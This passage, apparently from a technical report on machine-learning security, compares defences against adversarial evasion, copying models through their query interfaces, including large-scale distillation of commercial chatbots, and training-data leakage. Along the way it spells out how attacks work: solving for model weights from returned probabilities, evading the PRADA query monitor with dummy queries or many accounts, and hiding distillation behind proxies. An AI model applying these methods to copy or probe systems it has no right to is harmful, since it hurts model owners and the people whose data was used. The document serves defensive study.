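The formula works for any classifier, but noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, and an ordinary classifier recognises little through it. Its votes are spread across many labels, so no label gets a large enough share for a certificate. Developers have usually dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images, which a company with a fixed classifier could not do. ETSI describes smoothing in this form and lists it under model hardening, as a change to the model.

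A later version of smoothing passes each noisy copy through a denoiser before the classifier, which then receives images like those it was trained on. Vassilev and colleagues mention work that uses a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, with a standard, highly accurate classifier. The proof still holds because it applies to the denoiser and classifier together, as one function from images to labels. This version does not alter the classifier, so by ETSI's test it belongs with the model-agnostic defences, even though the noise, the vote and the formula are the same as before.

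A diffusion cleaner uses much the same parts as smoothing, a denoiser and a classifier, but it normally cleans one noisy copy of the input and uses the classifier's answer for that copy. Smoothing repeats the process on many noisy copies and counts the answers, so both the denoiser and the classifier must run for every copy. Its guarantee is based on the same randomness that made cleaners so hard to test.

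Tramèr points out that a certified classifier can serve as a detector if it rejects every image that lacks a certificate. If the operator accepts only images with a certified radius of more than 0.64, an attacker who starts from such an image has to move it more than 1.28, twice the threshold, to get a wrong answer accepted. At any smaller distance, the point halfway between the original and altered images would lie inside both certified regions and would need two different labels. But the operator also rejects every legitimate image with a smaller radius.

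### Costs and access

Feature squeezing takes so little computation that it can be tried on almost any classifier, and a company that can choose its supplier can combine it with adversarial training. In a test on digits with changes of up to 0.4, Xu and colleagues measured 87.6% accuracy with colour reduction alone, 14.8% with an adversarially trained network alone, and 94.2% with both. The attackers in that test did not adapt to the colour reduction, so the figures apply only to attacks by people who don't know about it. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, only smoothing offers a guarantee, but it covers only small changes, and the company must decide whether those are the changes it fears.

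| | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Diffusion cleaning | Smoothing with a denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Under evasion, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under evasion, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Not in the survey; fits under evasion, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | ETSI lists smoothing under evasion as a change to the model; this version makes none |
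| Cost in accuracy | None in the classifier, but false alarms on 4% to 8% of clean images | 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on digits | Depends on the noise; too much changes what the image shows | Some loss, which grows with the noise |
| Overhead per query | Two or three extra runs of the classifier | Small autoencoders, plus at least one extra run of the classifier if MagNet compares probabilities | No extra runs of the classifier, but many of the diffusion model; nine in a weak version | Hundreds or thousands of runs of both networks |
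| Attackers who know of the defence | Fooled an early version on every image tried; 68% success on digits against a later one | At least 99% success, even without its parameters | Left a weak version with an estimated 14.1% accuracy | Cannot change the answer within the certified radius, apart from a small chance of error in the estimate; free to go beyond it |
| Access the defender needs | Queries that return probabilities, and clean images | Queries, with probabilities for some checks, and clean images to train the autoencoders | Queries, and a diffusion model for similar images | Queries, in large numbers, and a denoiser for similar images |

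## Case: protecting a model from being copied through its interface

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's prediction service and sent it 650 queries. Amazon then charged a hundredth of a cent per answer, so the queries cost about seven cents. They used the answers to build a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. A customer who copied someone else's model this way could stop paying to use it.

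A model's owner can make each answer less informative, restrict or monitor queries, or prepare to recognise a copy afterwards. Screening inputs for signs of tampering does not help against copying, because the copier may send ordinary inputs.

### Recovering the parameters from the answers

Logistic regression is especially easy to copy. It estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability p. With two features,

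p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β))

An attacker who sees the exact probability can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

Each query gives one linear equation in the three unknowns, so three queries are enough, as long as the three points do not lie on one line. Suppose the attacker picks the simplest ones:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
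| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β |

So β is 0.5, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1, and the attacker has the whole model. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs d + 1 suitable queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied yes-or-no models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries does not depend on how much training data the owner collected.

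Neural networks have no such direct solution, but an attacker can search for parameters that reproduce the recorded probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that gave the same label as the original on 99.96% of test inputs. *PRADA* (2018) reports that this method does not work on deep networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters. To copy networks of that size, attackers train a substitute on the original's answers instead of trying to recover its parameters.

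### Making the answers less informative

If the owner rounds the three probabilities in the example to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. The copy's probabilities are slightly wrong, but the line where the answer changes from yes to no has hardly moved.

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the scores of a multiclass logistic regression model. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, though it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attack on them uses the exact score to tell which path an input took, and rounding makes different paths look the same. With three or four decimal places, the attack did much worse on four of the six classification trees.

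An owner can also return only the label. The three queries would then return "yes", "yes" and "no", which is too little information to solve the equations. But the attacker can train a rough copy, query the inputs where its predictions are least certain, and retrain it on the answers. For yes-or-no models, this gave more than 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries on average, about 20 times as many as solving the equations required. Copying small neural networks from labels took 108,200 queries on average for 99.16% agreement, which would have cost about $11 at Amazon's price.

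For deep networks, hiding the probabilities makes even less difference. In the *PRADA* experiments on digits and road signs, hiding them lowered a copy's agreement with the original by at most three percentage points, but it made the copies less useful for evasion. When the attacker had the original's answers for 500 digits, adversarial examples made on the copy fooled the original 65% of the time if those answers included probabilities and 48% if they didn't.

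An attack called Knockoff nets doesn't need inputs like the ones in the original training set. As *DAWN* (2019) describes it, the attacker sends the target model natural images from an unrelated collection and uses the answers to fine-tune a large pretrained network. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) finds that returning only labels does not prevent the attack. Adding noise to the probabilities while keeping the top label correct is no better, since the attacker can discard everything except the top label, as *D-ADD* (2025) points out.

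These defences leave the labels correct because customers are paying for them, but an attacker can use correct labels to train a copy. As ETSI describes it, boundary differential privacy gives up some correctness by randomising answers only for inputs close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. Without the noise, an attacker could locate the boundary by taking one input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no", querying the point halfway between them, and repeatedly halving the gap. The noise makes this search unreliable near the boundary, and ETSI reports that no number of queries will locate the boundary more precisely than a limit the owner sets.

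The defence makes the service worse for customers with borderline cases, such as a lender assessing an applicant who only just qualifies. Its protection is also limited, since a copy that is wrong only in a narrow zone may be good enough for the thief.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

A query limit only slows copying, just as it only slows evasion. At 100 queries an hour per account, an attacker with one account can make the 41 queries needed to copy a typical logistic regression in under half an hour. The 108,200 queries needed to copy a small neural network would take 45 days, or about 11 hours with 100 accounts.

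PRADA looks for suspicious patterns in each client's queries. Many copying attacks create new inputs by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the same distances between inputs keep recurring. The distances between ordinary customers' inputs should come closer to a bell curve. The monitor works as follows:

1. When a query arrives, find the distance between it and the nearest stored query that got the same label.
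2. Add this distance to the client's list. Once the list has more than 100 entries, start testing it.
3. Leave out any distance more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 if the remaining distances fit a bell curve and lower if they do not.
5. Raise an alarm if W is below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.96 on handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms for simulated honest clients. It detected two attacks that alter real digits, one after 120 queries and the other after 130. It took 5,560 queries to detect Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which starts with 5,000 random inputs.

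Even a quick alarm comes after the attacker has learned something. A copy trained on the original's answers for 50 real digits agreed with it on about 70% of test digits, and one trained on 500 agreed on 93%.

Attacks on a road-sign model were harder to detect. PRADA needed a threshold of 0.87 to avoid false alarms, and at that setting it missed an attack whose larger changes happened to produce natural-looking distances. A threshold of 0.94 caught the attack after 440 queries, but it also produced many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. ETSI's statement that PRADA caught every earlier attack without a false alarm is still correct, because the PRADA researchers had devised the missed attack themselves.

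An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries to make the distances fit a bell curve. The researchers estimated that this takes three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. The true number may be higher, because they calculated which distances the attacker would need without creating the images, and several simple ways of creating them failed. Spreading the queries over many accounts is easier, since PRADA examines each client separately. ETSI describes another monitor that pools the queries of clients who may be working together, but it was designed for decision trees.

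Knockoff nets avoids the problem by using natural images, and both *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* and *D-ADD* find that PRADA is not suited to detecting it. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* proposes checking whether a client's images come from a general collection or are the kind the model normally receives. This works only if the attacker lacks images of the second kind, and a competitor in the same business probably has plenty. *MISLEADER* (2025) finds that most existing defences depend on the attacker's queries being unusual in this way, and proposes one that doesn't, based on an ensemble of distilled models.

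ETSI also recommends ensembles as a defence against copying, and presents their greater resistance as a research finding. Its wording closely follows a passage by Tramèr and colleagues, who suspected that ensembles would be harder to copy but had not tested any.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

An owner who cannot prevent copying may still be able to show that a rival's model is a copy. A fingerprint is a set of inputs on which a copy would behave differently from an independently trained model. One method uses gradient descent to find inputs close to the decision boundary, where independent models are likely to disagree. If the suspect model gives most of these inputs the same labels as the original does, it is probably a copy. Another method uses adversarial examples that fool the original and its copies but not other models. ETSI reports that this second type of fingerprint survives almost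 all copying methods, although a strong adaptive attack can remove it.

Watermarking is the only entry in this row of ETSI's table that changes the model. The owner plants a backdoor in the model using secret images with chosen labels. These images might be training photographs with a line of text added, pictures unrelated to the task, or a particular pattern of noise.

Suppose the owner of a ten-label classifier chose labels at random for 20 secret images. An unrelated model would match about two. If a suspect model matches all 20, chance is not a believable explanation. The owner should also be able to prove that the images and labels existed before the dispute, for example by depositing them with a third party. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could search a rival's model for odd answers and present them as a watermark.

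The watermark carries over if the thief copies the parameters. It may not carry over to a substitute trained on the model's answers, because the attacker has no reason to send the secret images and so never records the labels that reveal the watermark. Watermarking is therefore better suited to stolen weights than to copying through queries, which is the attack ETSI's table covers. ETSI would protect the weights with encryption and secure hardware.

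DAWN puts the watermark in the answers instead. The operator deliberately gives wrong labels for a small share of a client's queries and records them. If the client trains a substitute on the answers, the substitute learns those errors too. The original model does not change, so by ETSI's test this kind of watermarking is model-agnostic. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports that DAWN marks copies made with Knockoff nets, although the owner still has to be able to query the copy.

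According to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), thieves may also be able to remove the watermark from a deployed model or make it ineffective. The watermark is a kind of backdoor, so an obvious first step is to try methods for removing backdoors. An owner without a usable watermark can try dataset inference, which uses the original training data to test whether a suspect model derives from that data.

### Distillation of commercial language models

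Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is much like the substitute training described above, except that the answers are essays, code and worked solutions instead of labels.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through their interfaces on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these models since late 2024. The agencies say the companies hid their activity by using cloud providers, resellers and a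 grey market of proxy services, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies' advisory contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

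Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, pointed out that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson was referring to models that Chinese developers had released openly, so the comparison is only partly apt. The US agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale, the evasion of access restrictions and the breach of the providers' terms.

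AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. According to the review, distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

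A distiller may need surprisingly few answers. AsiaOne describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had them translated, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They were improving an already capable model, not reproducing o1, but a query limit low enough to prevent this would also stop many ordinary business customers.

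Larger campaigns are easier to notice, but checking accounts one at a time can still miss them. Lawfare reports that Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese labs using 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Google disclosed a separate attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The agencies therefore recommend that providers share information and compare activity across accounts and platforms. CyberInsider lists warning signs such as consumer subscriptions with the traffic of a large company, new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately, and automated activity around the clock. Unlike PRADA's test, these signs do not depend on the content of the queries, so they can also expose a distiller who asks natural questions.

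The agencies also advise providers to make answers subtly worse when confident that a request is part of a distillation campaign. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the provider would not tell the user. The PRADA researchers had similarly suggested that a classifier return the second or third most likely label once the monitor raises an alarm. An honest customer misidentified by the provider would pay for bad answers without knowing it.

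According to the advisory, distillers already run quality checks to detect altered answers and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. MiniMax reportedly redirected its activity to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to CyberInsider. Quality checks are easiest for code and mathematics, where a distiller can run the program or verify the result and discard the failures. Subtle damage to an essay or legal advice would be harder to find.

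Research from 2025 gives some reason to doubt these measures, but it does not settle how well they work on language models. *D-ADD* and *MISLEADER* both concern defences for classifiers, where an attacker can remove the noise from an answer by keeping only the top label. Text has no equivalent of the top label, so careful changes to it might do more damage to a student model. The providers' own figures for accounts and exchanges show that providers can identify some campaigns, but not how many they miss or how much their interventions weaken a student model.

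### Costs and access

An owner whose customers don't need probabilities should return only labels, or at least round the scores heavily, because this rules out the easiest attacks with almost no downside. Monitoring is worthwhile for an expensive model if the owner can connect related accounts. None of these measures will stop a patient competitor with suitable inputs and a large budget. Fingerprints and watermarks can support a legal claim against that competitor, but only if the owner finds the copy and can query it.

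| | Less informative answers | Query limit | PRADA | Fingerprinting | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Under model stealing, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under model stealing, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under model stealing, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under model stealing, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged | Under model stealing, as a change to the model |
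| Cost in accuracy | None for rounding or returning labels; some wrong answers with boundary noise | None | None in the model; false alarms range from none to many, depending on the traffic | None | Usually small; the model has to learn some extra answers |
| Overhead | Negligible | Negligible | About 1 to 30 MB of memory per client, and a comparison with stored queries each time | A search for suitable inputs, then queries to the suspect model | Extra training examples, then queries to the suspect model |
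| Attackers who know of the defence | Can train a substitute on labels alone | Can use many accounts | Can add dummy queries, use many accounts or send natural images | Can remove at least one kind of fingerprint | May remove the watermark, or avoid it by copying through queries; can keep the copy private |
| Access the defender needs | Control of the interface | Control of the interface | Each client's queries and the model's labels | Weights of the original, and queries to the suspect model | Training data and the ability to train, and queries to the suspect model |

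## Case: keeping training data from leaking

Researchers often test privacy attacks on hospital discharge records from Texas. A network learns from 10,000 records to predict a patient's main procedure from details such as diagnoses, injuries and age. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), one such network was right on 99.95% of its training records but only 51.77% of other records. An attacker who already has a patient's record can exploit this gap by submitting the record and guessing that it was in the training set only if the network's prediction is correct. When half the test records came from the training set, this method was right 74.2% of the time.

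A developer can reduce how much training data a model leaks by training it differently, or by leaving the model unchanged and altering its outputs. Only the first approach has produced a proof that the leak is small, and training with that guarantee usually makes the model less accurate and takes more computation.

### Guessing who was in the training set

An attacker can learn more from a model's loss on a record than from whether its prediction is correct. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.51 when p is 0.6. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simplest membership inference attack, which flags a record as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

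The attack works because of overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but it is not necessary. They also wrote a dishonest training program that hides membership information in a network's answers to secret inputs, with very little loss of accuracy.

An attack can do well on average and still fail to identify any training example with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss test on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy on new images. The test was right 60% of the time, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, came from the training set. Many images have a low loss because they are easy to classify. The test was much better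 at ruling images out, since none of the 1% with the highest loss came from the training set.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the hit rate (the share of training records that the attacker identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of outside records that the attacker mistakes for training records). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss test had a hit rate of zero.

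The LiRA attack accounts for how hard each record is to classify. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and converts each model's probability p for the correct label to the score ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the scores follow bell curves that average 4 with the record and 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3.5 from the target model would then be about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training set. For an easy record, the two averages would be nearly the same, and the attacker would learn little. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

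Large language models seem harder to attack with membership inference. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters. LiRA beat random guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Model inversion, the other attack in this row of ETSI's table, infers a model's inputs from its outputs. In one example, an attacker who has part of a patient's medical record tries to infer the patient's genotype from a model of similar patients.

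### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. It requires the procedure to be random, and to produce any given model with nearly the same probability whether or not one particular record is in the data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* gives the formal definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

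Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and it should be less than one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "this record was in the training set". If the record was there, the probability of getting such a model is the hit rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. So

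hit rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With a budget of 2, a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the hit rate is at most 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%.

| Budget ε | Highest possible hit rate at 1% false positives | Highest possible hit rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

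For a budget of 8, the formula gives a meaningless 2,981% in the first column. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives 99.97%, which is also useless.

Even a budget of 2 leaves some risk. If an attacker tests equal numbers of training records and outside records and reaches the 7.4% cap, 7.4 records are correctly identified as training data for every one wrongly identified. About 88% of these identifications are therefore correct, although the attacker misses most of the training records.

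The limit holds for every record, including the most unusual, and against attackers who can read the model's parameters or control all the other training data. Protection is weaker for a person who contributed several records. The effective budget is 4 for two records and 8 for four.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. The developer repeats these steps:

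1. Pick a random group of training examples, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss separately for each example.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient g is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divide by the expected group size.
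5. Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 4 and one example has the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10. Clipping multiplies it by 0.4 to give (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4, so the example can move the sum by at most 4. If the noise multiplier σ is also 4, the noise has a standard deviation of σC = 16, which hides the presence or absence of any one example. Patterns that many examples share survive because their gradients add up. If 600 clipped gradients point the same way, their sum can be as long as 2,400, while the noise in that direction is still about 16.

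Training normally and then adding noise to the finished parameters, though simpler, would ruin the model. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can change the parameters of a deep network, so the noise would have to be large enough for the worst case.

The accounting in step 6 matters as much as the noise. For one set of training choices, the best earlier theorem gave a budget of 9.34 after 100 passes through the data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* introduced a tighter method, the moments accountant, which gave 1.26 for the same training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a budget of 9.34 puts practically no cap on the hit rate, while a budget of 1.26 caps it at 3.5%.

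Developers can also use some of the privacy budget without noticing, because every trial run with different settings uses the same records and should count towards the budget. This is a problem because DP-SGD is highly sensitive to its settings, including the clipping limit, the noise and the group size (*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2025).

### The price in accuracy

In the 2016 experiments, a network for handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate without privacy protection. Its accuracy fell to 97% with a privacy budget of 8, 95% with a budget of 2 and 90% with a budget of 0.5. The budget of 2, which gives a useful guarantee, roughly tripled the number of errors.

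CIFAR-10 was harder, with accuracy falling from about 80% to 73%, 70% and 67% under privacy budgets of 8, 4 and 2. Even these results relied on first layers taken from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which the researchers treated as public data. Without privacy protection, the same design could reach 86% when all its layers were trained on CIFAR-10.

Using public data remains one of the best ways to reduce the accuracy lost to private training. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) compared several defences and got the best balance of privacy and accuracy by starting from a network trained on other data and then using DP-SGD. Matching the accuracy of an undefended network with DP-SGD alone required a privacy budget above 100.

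The loss of accuracy may also be uneven across groups. According to the 2025 survey, DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. This is probably because examples from small groups tend to produce unusual gradients, which clipping shortens and noise obscures.

### VaultGemma

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, but a language model may already have memorised personal details from the web during pre-training. In 2025 Google therefore released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained privately from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy budget ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

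| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, which slightly overstates its performance on HellaSwag. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 had a newer design and training method. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text the models wrote. On one set of AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2.

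The especially large gap on trivia fits the guarantee, which protects sequences of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. This helps protect a phone number posted once in a forum, but it also hinders the model from learning about an obscure river mentioned just as rarely.

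The guarantee also protects each sequence separately, so it is weaker for repeated text. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Text in seven sequences has an effective budget of up to 14, which is too high to cap the hit rate. The same weakness affects a person who posts under one name on many pages. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers know which data belong to whom. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is not private either.

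Google tested the model for memorised text by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model had reproduced some. The test would miss a fact that the model revealed in different words.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised processors. Each step used about 518,000 sequences, and groups this large dilute the noise. Sinha and McKenna advise developers with a fixed amount of computing to train a much smaller model than they otherwise would, on much larger groups of examples.

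VaultGemma was the largest open model of its kind in September 2025, and no larger one appears to have followed. Google has since been promoting private fine-tuning, the subject of the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* by McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026).

### Auditing with planted records

A proof of differential privacy applies only if the software does what the proof assumes, so one mistake in the clipping code could invalidate the privacy guarantee. To check the software, an auditor can create unusual records, known as canaries, add a random half of them to the training data, and run the strongest available membership attack on the trained model.

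The result gives a lower limit on the true budget, ε. If the attack finds 20% of the planted canaries with a false-positive rate of 1%, the hit rate is 20 times the false-positive rate, so ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer who claimed a budget of 2 has made an error. The auditor needs many canaries, because with 500 held out, a false-positive rate of 1% amounts to only five records.

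Auditors use unusual records because averages can hide a complete failure. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. It looks almost perfectly private when its leakage is averaged over a large dataset.

They then audited five published defences that had no proofs, using canaries and attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. All the models were at least 88% accurate on CIFAR-10, and none of the five defences protected the training data as well as DP-SGD did, even when DP-SGD used too little noise to give a meaningful guarantee. With a large privacy budget, the developer therefore has no useful proof, but clipping and a little noise may still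 protect people in practice.

Developers can run these tests with existing tools. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes an open-source framework for privacy audits, and Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents a library that combines auditing with tools for private training. For a quick check that doesn't require running an attack, a developer can calculate the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that this ratio closely tracks LiRA's success.

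### Disguising the confidence scores

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change the scores it returns. Many membership attacks use a classifier to predict from these scores whether an example was in the model's training data. Adversarial examples can fool this classifier as easily as any other, so *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds a small, carefully chosen disturbance to the scores to mislead it.

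The defender first trains a membership classifier of its own, since the attacker's is unknown. For each query, the defender then works in two phases:

1. Search for the smallest change to the scores that makes the defender's classifier give a probability of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The top label has to stay the same, and the scores still have to add up to 1.
2. Apply that change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a chosen limit.

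For example, the search might change the scores (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The distortion is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.60. If the limit is 0.30, the defender applies the change with probability one half. An attacker could discover both versions by sending the same record repeatedly, so the defender bases the random choice on a hash of the input so that a repeated query always gets the same answer.

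In the first tests of MemGuard, on a dataset of places people had visited, the strongest attack was right 81.1% of the time without the defence. When MemGuard distorted the scores by an average of about 0.8, every attack that Jia and colleagues tried fell to 50%, the same as guessing. These included two attacks adapted to MemGuard, one that rounded the scores and one that used adversarial training.

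However, the original tests of MemGuard did not include simpler attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* repeated the tests with attacks that compare a single number with a threshold. These were right 69.1% of the time on the location data and 74.2% on the Texas hospital records, while the original attack method was right about 50% of the time on both. The best attack on the hospital records was to guess "member" whenever the model predicted the procedure correctly. MemGuard cannot affect that attack because it is designed never to change the predicted label.

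Choquette-Choo and colleagues extracted even more information from the labels. They sent the model many slightly altered copies of a record and counted how often the label stayed the same, since the label tends to change less often for training records. On another model trained on the location data, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of a score-based attack from 92.6% to 50.0%, but the label-only attack stayed at 89.2%.

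That attack used up to 10,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-10, a related method matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries, which would have cost around 25 cents at one provider's prices. A query limit would slow the attacker, but using many accounts would bypass it.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger to a well-trained model. The networks were badly overfitted, with about 60% accuracy on new location records and 100% on those used in training. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes an attack that needs only one query, reports that earlier label-only attacks also struggled to identify many training records at low false-positive rates. Hiding the scores does remove some information, but the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) reasonably concludes that such defences are simple to add but may not protect privacy enough.

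### What the proof covers

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect the parameters, which determine every score and label. Its guarantee therefore covers all attacks on the model, including ones not yet invented. MemGuard's formal guarantees concern usefulness instead: labels do not change, and scores do not change much. Its privacy depends on the attacker's method resembling the defender's classifier, and an attacker who steals the weights can bypass it completely.

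Changing the model does not by itself provide a proof of privacy. Adversarial regularisation, for example, trains a classifier against a simulated membership attacker. On a dataset of shopping records, this reduced the best attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 59.5% and the classifier's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.6%. Stopping ordinary training early gave almost the same figures, 59.2% and 76.4%.

Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from copying the model. A competitor can train a substitute on the answers of a differentially private model as easily as on those of any other model. The substitute reveals no more about an individual patient than the original does, so the patients' data is still protected even though the owner has lost exclusive control of the model.

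Differential privacy also does not protect facts about whole groups. If hospital records show that one diagnosis nearly always leads to the same operation, a private model should learn that, because it is useful. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can then guess the operation, even if the patient's record was never in the data. For the same reason, differential privacy does not prevent every kind of model inversion. It also may not hide the share of training records that came from women, or a company secret that appears in hundreds of documents.

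### Costs and access

A developer with sensitive records should consider starting from a model trained on public data and fine-tuning it with DP-SGD, provided the fine-tuning records are the ones that need protection. An operator with a finished model can withhold its scores or make them less precise, but should assume that a determined attacker can still use the labels. MemGuard requires more than its place in ETSI's table suggests, because the defender must train a classifier on the model's scores for its actual training records, which a customer who bought the model may not have.

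| | DP-SGD | Auditing with planted records | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in ETSI's table | Under data extraction, as a change to the model | Not listed | Under data extraction, as a defence that leaves the model unchanged |
| Cost in accuracy | With a budget of 2, 3 points on digits and about 13 on CIFAR-10 in 2016; 3 to 29 points for VaultGemma against a newer model | Usually small; the model has to learn some odd records | None in the labels; the scores become less informative |
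| Overhead | A separate gradient for each example, and very large groups for language models; none per query | Many extra models to train for a strong attack | One small classifier to train, then a search for noise at every query |
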